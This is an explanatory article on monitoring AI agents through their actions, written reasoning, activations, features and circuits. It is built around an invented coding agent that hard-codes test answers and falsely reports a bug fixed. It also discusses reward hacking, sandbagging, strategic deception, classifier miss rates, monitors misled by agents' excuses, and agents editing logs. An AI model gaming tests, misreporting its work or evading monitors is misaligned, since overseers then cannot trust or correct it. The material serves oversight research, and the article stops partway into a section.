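# Choosing what to monitor in an AI system: outputs, written reasoning, activations, features or circuits

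## What can be watched inside and outside a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers now deploy them as agents, which search files, run commands and edit code, often for many steps without a person watching. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will behave as its developers intend, so developers add monitors. A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that reads evidence about an AI system and flags suspected misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a common arrangement in which a language model reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both.

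How well monitoring works depends on the system under review as well as on the monitor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and "other available evidence". This other evidence includes the numbers the network computes in producing each word.

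### A bug fixed only for the tests

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that counts the days between two dates but is off by one whenever the interval crosses 29 February. The project's test suite checks three pairs of dates. After two failed attempts, the agent opens the test file, adds three `if` statements to the function that return the expected number for those three pairs, and runs the tests. It then tells the user that the leap-year bug is fixed and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but the bug is still there, and almost any other pair of dates across a leap day would expose it.

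Researchers call this reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes it as passing tests without solving the underlying problem. *SpecBench* (2026) documents agents that memorised the visible tests in lookup tables instead of writing the implementation. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists a case from Carbon, a date-handling library, in which an agent wrote its logic to fit what the visible tests expected.

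Detection schemes treat the two parts of the invented case, the special-casing and the report, differently. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, treats a "narrow special-case fix" as enough for a verdict of hacking, but not an "unverified success claim", where the agent says that tests pass although its record shows no passing run. The second label would not apply to the leap-year agent, whose tests did pass. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, recommends changing the special-cased input slightly and rerunning the code. It also tells auditors to look in the agent's transcript for signs of intent, such as "let me just make the test pass", but only as supporting evidence.

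### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Following one token (a word or piece of a word) through the network shows where each kind of evidence comes from. Suppose the agent has written "The leap-year bug is now" and the next token will be "fixed".

An embedding table turns the last token, "now", into a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each with two modules. An attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, here perhaps the user's request and the failed test runs. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at that one position, independently of the others. Both modules add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals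 of networks, write the step as follows, leaving out a normalisation operation:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream midway through the layer, after attention has added its output. The stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP modules have added so far. This additive form lets researchers split a result into contributions from individual components.

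After the last layer, the unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. (The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, gives the same outline of embedding, blocks and unembedding.) The software uses those scores to pick "fixed", appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and token. A model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, is the tokens it writes before or between its actions. Other tokens form tool calls, which the software around the model executes, or the answer that the user reads. An action-only monitor is given only the tool calls and answers.

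Reasoning, tool calls and answers all come out of the same layers, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to treat the reasoning as a separate kind of evidence. First, information moves only upward through the layers within a single pass, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token. For a long enough chain of serial steps, the model therefore has to use the text as working memory. Second, developers typically reward a reasoning model for its final result and do not grade the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intent to misbehave. The written reasoning can still be incomplete, because a model can do some of its reasoning in activations and write down only the harmless part.

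### Two meanings of "level"

People who talk about monitoring a model at different levels conflate two things. The first is where in the process the evidence comes from. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses this sense when it lists actions, activations and chain of thought as possible sources. Most researchers distinguish black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and text outputs, from white-box methods, which also use its weights and activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, classes written reasoning as black-box. It is text, even though users may never see it.

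The second meaning is how finely an analyst divides the evidence. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys the units that researchers intervene on, from whole layers to single neurons to directions that span multiple neurons. A network has few enough layers to test each one easily, but finding information in a layer doesn't show how the network encodes or uses it. Researchers can learn more from finer units, but there are far more of them to search.

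Moving from written reasoning to activations adds evidence that the text may lack, while moving from activations to features divides up numbers the analyst already had. In the table below, the first three rows differ in where the evidence comes from, and the last two in how finely they divide the activations. The right-hand column is hypothetical because what a monitor shows depends on the model and the tool.

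| Level | Where it arises | What a monitor could see in the leap-year case |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and answers | Tokens that software executes or shows to the user | The three pairs of test dates inside `if` statements, and a message that the bug is fixed |
| Written reasoning | Tokens the model writes before or between actions | A remark about returning whatever the tests want, or only an ordinary-looking plan |
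| Activations | The list of numbers at a given layer and token | A high score from a probe (a small classifier that predicts a label from activations) at the word "fixed" |
| Features | Single directions or units within activations | High values on a direction that researchers have labelled "hard-coded answer" |
| Circuits | Connections between components or features | A path from the expected values in the test file to the constants in the patch |

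### Neurons, directions, features and circuits

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation, meaning one number in the list. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates. If an activation has two neurons with values 2 and 1, and a direction gives them weights 0.6 and 0.8, the reading along that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. An analyst can check neurons one at a time, but there are infinitely many directions, so finding a useful one usually means learning the weights from data.

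A feature is a direction or unit that stands for one concept, such as "leap year" or "this text is a test file". Researchers use the word for four different objects, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026): neurons, linear directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit. They also define it differently. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of its concept and causally affect the model's behaviour. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define a feature as a unit that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human would recognise it. The causal requirement matters when a monitor relies on a feature, because a direction can correlate with special-casing in one set of examples without playing any part in producing it.

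Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that activates for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model of how this could work. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the five directions can point outward in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 on its own direction, 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. A bias b of −0.31 then reduces feature 1 to 0.69 and leaves the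 others at zero. If features 1 and 3 are active together, their directions largely cancel and the strongest reading falls on feature 2, which is inactive. After the bias, only feature 2 remains. So the scheme works as long as features are rarely active at the same time.

Superposition is the main motive for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Recent work challenges this motive. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them active. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known image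 model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. The two results weaken the case against reading neurons directly, but they do not show that every concept an overseer cares about has its own neuron.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together compute a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe it as a subgraph of the model's computation, whose nodes are attention modules, MLPs or features and whose edges are the flows of information between them. An overseer monitoring features could see that something like "expected test value" is active while the agent writes its patch, and could use the circuit to check whether that feature helped to produce the constants in the code.

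### Errors, lies, strategic deception and hidden goals

The message that the bug is now fixed could come about in several ways, and the differences decide what a monitor has to detect.

It could be an error, since the agent may have taken the three listed pairs to be the only inputs the function would ever receive. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define inaccuracy as holding a false belief. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's own belief, made with the intent that a receiver take it as true. To estimate what a model believes, they ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and they count a belief only if the answers agree. An overseer could do the same with the agent by asking, in a fresh conversation, whether the patched function handles a new pair of dates. The benchmark covers only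 false statements, not omissions. If the agent had written only that all tests pass, it would have misled the user without lying in this sense.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome. The paper contrasts this with conditioned deception, where a cue triggers misleading behaviour without any model of the listener's mind, as when a dog has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. A coding agent might likewise have acquired the habit of writing "fixed" after tests pass. Counterfactual trials are needed to distinguish such a habit from strategic deception. If the agent drops the claim once it learns that the user has already read the patch, the claim looks strategic, but if it writes the same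 sentence regardless, habit is the simpler explanation.

Whether an agent is pursuing a hidden goal depends on the purpose of its conduct. It might special-case tests to get high scores regardless of what its users want or, more seriously, to get flawed code into the project. The agent can pursue such a goal across many tasks while making only true statements, so a perfect lie detector could miss it. Smith and colleagues use "scheming" to mean a system's use of strategic deception to subvert safety tests and controls.

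Researchers who want known examples of bad behaviour often train a model to have a specific one, and call the result a model organism. They then know what the model does, but may not know whether it is deceiving strategically or has learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues raise this doubt about models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. A detector that works on reflexive misbehaviour may not work on strategic deception.

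### How to score a monitor

Most monitors produce a suspicion score, and the overseer picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. For example, a monitor might score nine agent runs. The four in which the agent special-cased the tests score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless runs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags three of the four bad runs. Its recall, the share of bad runs it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless runs, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%.

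AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a monitor's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad run above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Pairing each of the four bad runs with each of the five harmless runs gives 20 pairs. The bad runs at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five harmless runs, the one at 0.6 outscores four and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The bad run therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

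A figure like 0.85 can make a monitor look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 real runs involve special-casing, and the monitor keeps its 75% recall and 20% false positive rate. It would catch seven or eight of the ten and raise 198 false alarms, so a reviewer would open about 27 flagged runs for each real case.

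## Deciding what to catch and whether internals can add anything

Recall, false positive rate and AUROC all compare a monitor's flags with the correct labels, so an overseer has to decide what makes a run bad before choosing what to monitor. For the leap-year agent, "bad" could mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

| Claim | What the overseer has to show | Evidence that could settle it |
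|---|---|---|
| The statement "the bug is fixed" is false | The function still fails on some dates | The patch, run on new pairs of dates |
| The agent knows that the statement is false | It holds the opposite belief while it writes the message | Answers to neutral questions, written reasoning or a probe on activations, ideally in agreement |
| The agent is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) | It could have fixed the function and deliberately held back | A correct fix under other conditions, for the ability; reasoning or internals, for the purpose |
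| The agent has a lasting hidden goal | The same aim shapes its conduct across many tasks | Consistent behaviour in unfamiliar situations, with reasoning or internals that point to the same aim |

The first claim requires nothing from inside the model. An interpretability tool could at best find the failure sooner.

Sandbagging is harder, because a gap in performance doesn't show what caused it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to do badly on maths questions in English and normally in any other language. The contrast shows that the model has the ability, but it could come from a learned reflex rather than deliberate underperformance. Cooney and colleagues quote the makers of another set of sandbagging models, who wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

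A single dangerous action may be a mistake that will never recur. Evidence that the model also had a hidden, misaligned goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm. Cooney and colleagues add that a model could probably have such a goal without being aware enough of it to report it, so even an honest denial would not rule it out.

### Marr's levels, and choosing a level by habit

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system does and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register. At the computational level,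 the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers as decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, carrying to the next column when needed. At the implementation level, it might use gears or a silicon chip.

A computational account of the leap-year agent might be that it produces whatever patch makes the tests pass. An algorithmic account might be that it reads the expected values in the test file and copies them into conditions. An implementation account would identify the attention modules and MLPs that do the copying.

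He and colleagues analyse deception in the same way. Their questions at the computational level include what purpose deception serves in a model's overall behaviour and what would count as lying for an AI system. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to determine the output. At the implementation level, they ask whether those representations sit in particular parts of the network or are spread throughout it. They thought most research up to 2024 had focused on implementation and left the computational level relatively unexplored.

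Researchers can describe an AI system's implementation in terms of neurons, circuits or whole modules. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers typically choose among such units arbitrarily, for example because earlier studies used them. One case they cite is the assumption, based on earlier findings, that interpretable concepts would be found in single neurons.

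Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a related tendency to assume that a behaviour has its basis at the level where a method gave a promising result. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. They cite work on the brain's prefrontal cortex, where experimenters could still decode task variables from a population of neurons after leaving out the individually selective ones. A study of single neurons would have missed that structure.

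These critics are concerned with explanation, which demands more than monitoring does. If a feature reliably separates special-cased patches from real fixes, an overseer can use it without knowing whether it is the right unit of explanation. Habit causes problems earlier, when the overseer chooses what question to ask. An overseer who starts from a dictionary of features will tend to look for one that resembles deception, and may never consider testing the patch on a few new dates.

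Hu and colleagues also warn that a network can represent information without using it. This matters for monitoring because a feature for "expected test value" might be active whenever the agent opens the test file, even in honest runs.

### Truths about the input, the hidden state and the process

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) sorts claims by what makes them true, which is a more direct way to decide whether internals could help.

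Some claims are about the input, such as "the test file lists three pairs of dates", and anyone with the transcript can check them. Others are about the hidden state and can be established from the activation alone, such as "the activation at the word 'fixed' encodes the fact that the patch handles only three pairs". A third kind is about the whole process behind the output, including what the model plans or intends, such as "the agent wrote 'fixed' so that the user would stop checking". Denamganaï places most of what overseers care about in this third kind, but an overseer without access to what the model knows can check only the claims about the input. Researchers call the problem of getting at that knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge".

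The paper also defines what a given monitor could establish. Let π be one forward pass of the model, comprising its weights, its input and the computation. Let X be whatever the monitor reads, such as the transcript or an activation. The monitor's input settles a claim if the claim is true of every forward pass that would have given the monitor the same input:

A_X(x) = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = x }

Here A(π′) is the set of claims that are true of forward pass π′, and A_X(x) is the set of claims that the monitor can settle after reading x. If a sincerely mistaken agent and a lying one could both have produced the leap-year transcript, a monitor that reads only the transcript can't settle whether the agent lied. If the activations of two such agents would always differ at the word "fixed", a monitor that also read the activation there could settle it.

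A monitor with both the transcript and the activations can therefore settle every claim that a transcript monitor can, and can do better only on claims that the transcript leaves open. A monitor with only the activations may miss details that are obvious in the transcript, such as which dates appear in the `if` statements, because activations need not encode every detail of the input.

By this test, internals cannot help determine whether the bug is fixed, because the patch is in the transcript. They might help show what the agent knew and what it was trying to do. Denamganaï's own experiment did not test those cases, because it used a tool that translates activations into English and checked only claims about the input.

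### An upper limit on what internals can add

Denamganaï's definition requires certainty, but overseers usually work with probabilities. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that suits overseers better. The paper addresses the "elicitation confounder", the possibility that a white-box tool appears to help an investigator who could have got the same information by questioning the model more skilfully.

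The investigator's job is to predict Y, the model's yes-or-no output on a new input X. Without white-box access, the investigator has D, a transcript of earlier questions and answers, and V, an explanation obtained from the model. One way to obtain V is to start the model's reply with "yes, because" and let it continue. W is the output of a white-box tool. Let Acc(D, V) be the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from D, V and X, and let Acc(D, V, W) be the best accuracy with W added. Then

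0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much, on average, learning W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. Its unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the right-hand one, Zhong and colleagues start from the fact that the best predictor always guesses the likelier answer, so its accuracy can improve by at most the average amount that W changes the probability of a "yes". Pinsker's inequality limits that change to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence between the predictions with and without W, averaged over all cases, equals the mutual information.

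Suppose W carries 0.02 nats. Half of that is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1, so the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, for example from 75% to 85%. A gain of 5 points requires a quarter as much information, 0.005 nats, because of the square root.

A tool can come very close to the limit. Suppose an investigator thinks the agent is 50% likely to special-case its next task, and the tool's output moves that probability to either 60% or 40%. The tool provides 0.0201 nats of information and raises the investigator's best possible accuracy from 50% to 60%.

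The actual gain can also fall far short of the bound. Suppose the agent special-cases 10% of its tasks, and a tool sorts the tasks into two equal groups, one in which the agent special-cases 20% of tasks and one in which it special-cases none. The tool carries about 0.075 nats of information, so the formula allows a gain in accuracy of up to 19 points. The actual gain is zero, because "It won't special-case this one" remains the best guess in both groups and is right 90% of the time with or without the tool. The tool would still help a reviewer, since half of the tasks would need no review. When bad runs are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor's usefulness, and so is a bound on accuracy.

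The formula also compares ideal predictors. A real investigator who has overlooked something in the transcript might gain more than the bound because the tool happens to draw attention to it. That would still be a practical benefit, though asking the model a better question might have achieved the same with less effort.

Finally, Y is what the model will do, which may reveal little about why. The derivation only requires Y to have two possible values, so an overseer could instead define Y as whether a statement is a lie. The bound would still hold, but the overseer would need to know which statements were lies to estimate anything from it.

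### Why activations can make a worse monitor

A network computes its activations from the text and its weights, so an observer with both and unlimited computing power would learn nothing new from them. Activations can still help a real overseer, whose computing power is limited, because the model has already done the computation, but the overseer must be able to interpret the result.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed a measure of information that, unlike Shannon information, takes the reader into account. They fix a family of predictors, such as all linear probes, and count only the reduction in uncertainty that the best predictor in the family can achieve. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that encrypting a text leaves its Shannon information about a subject unchanged, although most readers can no longer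 use it. Computation such as decryption can increase usable information, but it can never increase Shannon information.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to the internals of networks. A representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can contain a lot of information about the label, but very little that a simple probe can use. For example, suppose two numbers in an activation are each +1 or −1 at random, and the agent is lying exactly when they are equal. A linear probe's score can only rise or fall steadily with each number, so the best such probe gives every case a 50% probability of lying. If the overseer multiplies the two numbers first, the product is +1 when the agent is lying and −1 when it isn't.

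Every level of monitoring needs a readout, a procedure that turns the evidence into a judgement. For actions and written reasoning, any person or language model that reads English and code can do this. For activations, somebody has to build the readout and show that it works. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, most white-box tools gave no reliable gain, even though the models had the hidden rule in their weights. Denamganaï notes that a monitor that reads a single activation can also miss content that attention carries from earlier text to later behaviour by a route that bypasses that activation.

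Instances of a behaviour might even share no internal sign that a monitor could read. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks because its search keeps finding them, although no component stands for "discovered attack". An opponent could learn the pattern from the moves, but a probe on the program's internals might find nothing. They don't think language models work quite this way, but use the example to show that regular behaviour needn't have a single internal cause.

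An overseer can test whether a readout adds anything by comparing two probes, as *Conditional probing* (2021) describes. One probe receives a baseline and the representation under study, and the other receives only the baseline. For the coding agent, the baseline could be a transcript monitor's suspicion score, and the representation could be the activation at "fixed". If the first probe predicts better on new runs, the activation adds something that probes of this type can use. If it doesn't, a more powerful probe might still find something.

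### The labelling problem

Like any evaluation of a monitor, that comparison needs runs with known labels. An overseer can label false statements about code by running the code. But to label a statement as deceptive, the overseer has to know what the model believed, which is what a deception detector is supposed to reveal. Smith and colleagues consider this labeling problem the main bottleneck in research on AI deception.

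They explain the difficulty in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. Someone who knows two of these about a rational agent can usually guess the third reasonably well. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food and safety, so they can infer its beliefs from what it does. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so its actions alone leave both its desires and its beliefs uncertain. Its beliefs also change with the context far more than an animal's do. In a conversation without tools, it can only make statements, so if it contradicts itself, an observer has no independent action to show which statement it believed.

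One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents beneath the White House and could easily cover up an incident there. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But the reply also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a short story would, so Gemini may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

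In another test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. A scorer who looked only at the letter would record a deception, but a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain what it was doing.

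A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty talking it out of that identity. With the characters from MASK, a single request to stop roleplaying almost always brought Gemini's real identity back. So Gemini may have been sincere when it said "I am Qwen", even though that contradicts what it would say in other contexts.

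Smith and colleagues examine several workarounds and judge each useful but insufficient. Researchers could label examples using the chain of thought, where models sometimes state an intent to deceive. Any deception the model didn't write down would then be labelled honest, and a detector that only recognised written scheming could get a perfect score. Researchers could instead fine-tune a known belief into a model, but they would still have to check that the model had adopted it. They could also study agents carrying out tasks, whose actions give more evidence than conversation does. The leap-year agent would still be a doubtful case, because Smith and colleagues think behaviour such as modifying tests to pass them is probably reflexive. They still consider it worth detecting because it does harm whatever the model believes.

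Cooney and colleagues, at UK AISI, responded by building models whose beliefs they could check. They targeted lies rather than strategic deception, so they only had to establish what a model believed. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then fine-tuned 13 of their own from two Qwen models. Each reasons about its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought and denies it in its answers. One assumes that every user is a woman. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses the feminine forms, but when the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it replies that it has no information.

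The researchers had trained these models on written reasoning, so the reasoning itself could have been a habit. To check, they gave the models unfamiliar tasks in which the belief would matter only indirectly. Of the models with a belief about the user's gender, the older Qwen model acted on it in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. The sandbagging models reasoned about holding back on 94% of new maths questions.

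This is better evidence of belief than most earlier work offered, but it is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model holds a belief it denies already means detecting a lie, so the test set can include only lies that some method can detect. Here the method was reading the chain of thought, and the researchers discarded runs in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. A monitor that read the chain of thought then did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where 0.5 is chance). The monitors based on activations or output probabilities had medians between 0.50 and 0.65. Because the researchers selected runs by their chain of thought, these figures are not a fair ranking of the levels.

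How much the circularity matters depends on what the overseer wants to claim. Cooney and colleagues describe a strong hope that detectors could support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability, which they consider well out of reach of current methods. Their weak hope is that a detector adds one useful signal to an audit. To meet it, showing that a model does something harmful and that the detector helps to catch it may be enough. An overseer of the coding agent could label runs by testing each patch on new dates, then train monitors at every level and compare them against those labels. A flag from one of these monitors would be evidence of special-casing, but would not establish that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

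## Watching actions and answers

An action-only monitor is the easiest to build of those an overseer could compare on the labelled runs, because the software around the agent already handles every tool call and answer.

### From log to flag

The first component is a log of the user's requests, the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer, kept where the agent cannot edit it. Kezendirane (2026) built a small version in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An agent had to check four orders against delivery records and could act only through ten named tools. Every call went into a log on the host, and the monitor's input marked any text written by the agent as untrusted.

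The second component is a scorer, and the simplest kind is a fixed rule. Kezendirane showed an agent a score for the share of orders marked complete. The agent could inflate it by dropping orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Two rules, one for each trick, caught all 14 episodes in which the agent tried either, and flagged one of 35 honest failures. But Kezendirane used the same two conditions to decide which episodes counted as exploits, which makes the result less impressive. The rules would also miss any trick nobody had thought of.

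A language model can in principle recognise a new trick. Developers give it the log and a definition of misbehaviour, and ask for a score or a verdict. Kezendirane tried this with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on scripted episodes in which the agent padded the list with extra orders and completed those. Gemini's instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Gemini had the evidence it needed and usually described the padding correctly, but it flagged none of 25 new episodes.

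Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in everyday use. In auto mode, a language model classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the check. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad command, and tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, restoring both made the classifier worse. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

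The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a single yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. The second runs only on what the first has flagged. It reads the same input and reasons about it.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
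| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which an agent, trying to help, goes beyond what the user authorised. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are overeager. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them and raise about 850 false alarms, while both stages together would catch about eight and raise 40. The two-stage miss rate of 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

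Anthropic words the instructions for each stage to control how strict it is. If a monitor gives a numerical score, the overseer can run it on a sample of harmless runs and set the threshold according to how many false alarms reviewers can handle. If reviewers can check 20 false alarms a day and the agent completes 2,000 harmless runs a day, the overseer would set the threshold at the score that 1% of harmless runs exceed.

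A threshold chosen for one monitor may not suit another. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six language models for the probability, from 0 to 100, that a transcript showed reward hacking. At a threshold of 50, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 2.2% of the clean transcripts, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% because its scores were generally high.

Flagged actions then need a response. In auto mode, the agent first receives the refusal and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands over to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents also reads their reasoning. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of runs, and OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed them.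 Many came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour.

### Applying it to the leap-year agent

Auto mode would allow the leap-year patch without checking it, because the agent edited a file inside the project. That is reasonable for a system meant to stop irreversible damage, since users can inspect and undo such edits. An overseer who wants to catch special-casing needs a different monitor.

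That monitor should read tool results, even though they may contain planted instructions. It would find three oddly specific pairs of dates in the patch from the tool calls alone, but it could match them to the expected values only if it also saw the contents of the test file.

A rule could make this comparison with little compute by flagging any patch whose new conditions contain values copied from the tests. It would not flag a legitimate exception, such as the one for century years that are not leap years. The overseer could then run the patched function on new dates. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by programming agents, supports using hidden tests as a first filter to reduce calls to a language-model judge. On its unambiguous problems, no outright hack passed all the hidden tests. A patch that is faulty but not a hack can also fail them, so a language model or a person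 still has to read the log of each failure.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how well language models catch coding agents that cheat. They altered coding tests to contradict the written task, so any agent that passed must have broken the specification. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, acting as monitors, caught 86–89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems. On tasks in real projects with many files, Sonnet caught 42–50% and Opus 57–65%.

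These monitors also read the agents' explanations, which sometimes misled them. In one task, an agent had to stop a database tool from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. The agent satisfied the test and cited "backward compatibility" as the reason, which the monitor accepted. The models all date from 2025, and both agents and monitors have improved since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current performance. The drop from short problems to large projects is more likely to persist, because a monitor has to understand a project to recognise a bad excuse.

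### Why start with actions

An agent has to issue a command to leak a password or delete a database, so a monitor that blocks the command prevents the harm whatever the agent was thinking. Blocking is the right response to all four reasons Anthropic gives for why an agent might attempt something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of its own.

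Watching actions also avoids much of the labelling problem. A reviewer can tell that a command would delete a shared database without having to decide what the model believed. A company that rents a closed model can log its tool calls without access to the weights or the raw reasoning. An agent that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning must still act to carry them out. However, monitors that read the reasoning as well as the actions often catch more.

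Automated review of actions can also do far better than the human review it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and approved the agent's commands as they went. At one point the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human approval would have contributed almost nothing. The gap is very large, although Anthropic was testing its own product and people working on their own code might have been more careful.

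Actions also leave traces that investigators can use later. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a note from the evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other records, because current systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. Rein warns that these records help only as long as an agent cannot tamper with them. Overseers should therefore treat an agent's transcripts and outputs as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. If the leap-year agent could edit its log, it could remove the step where it opened the test file.

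### One action, several motives

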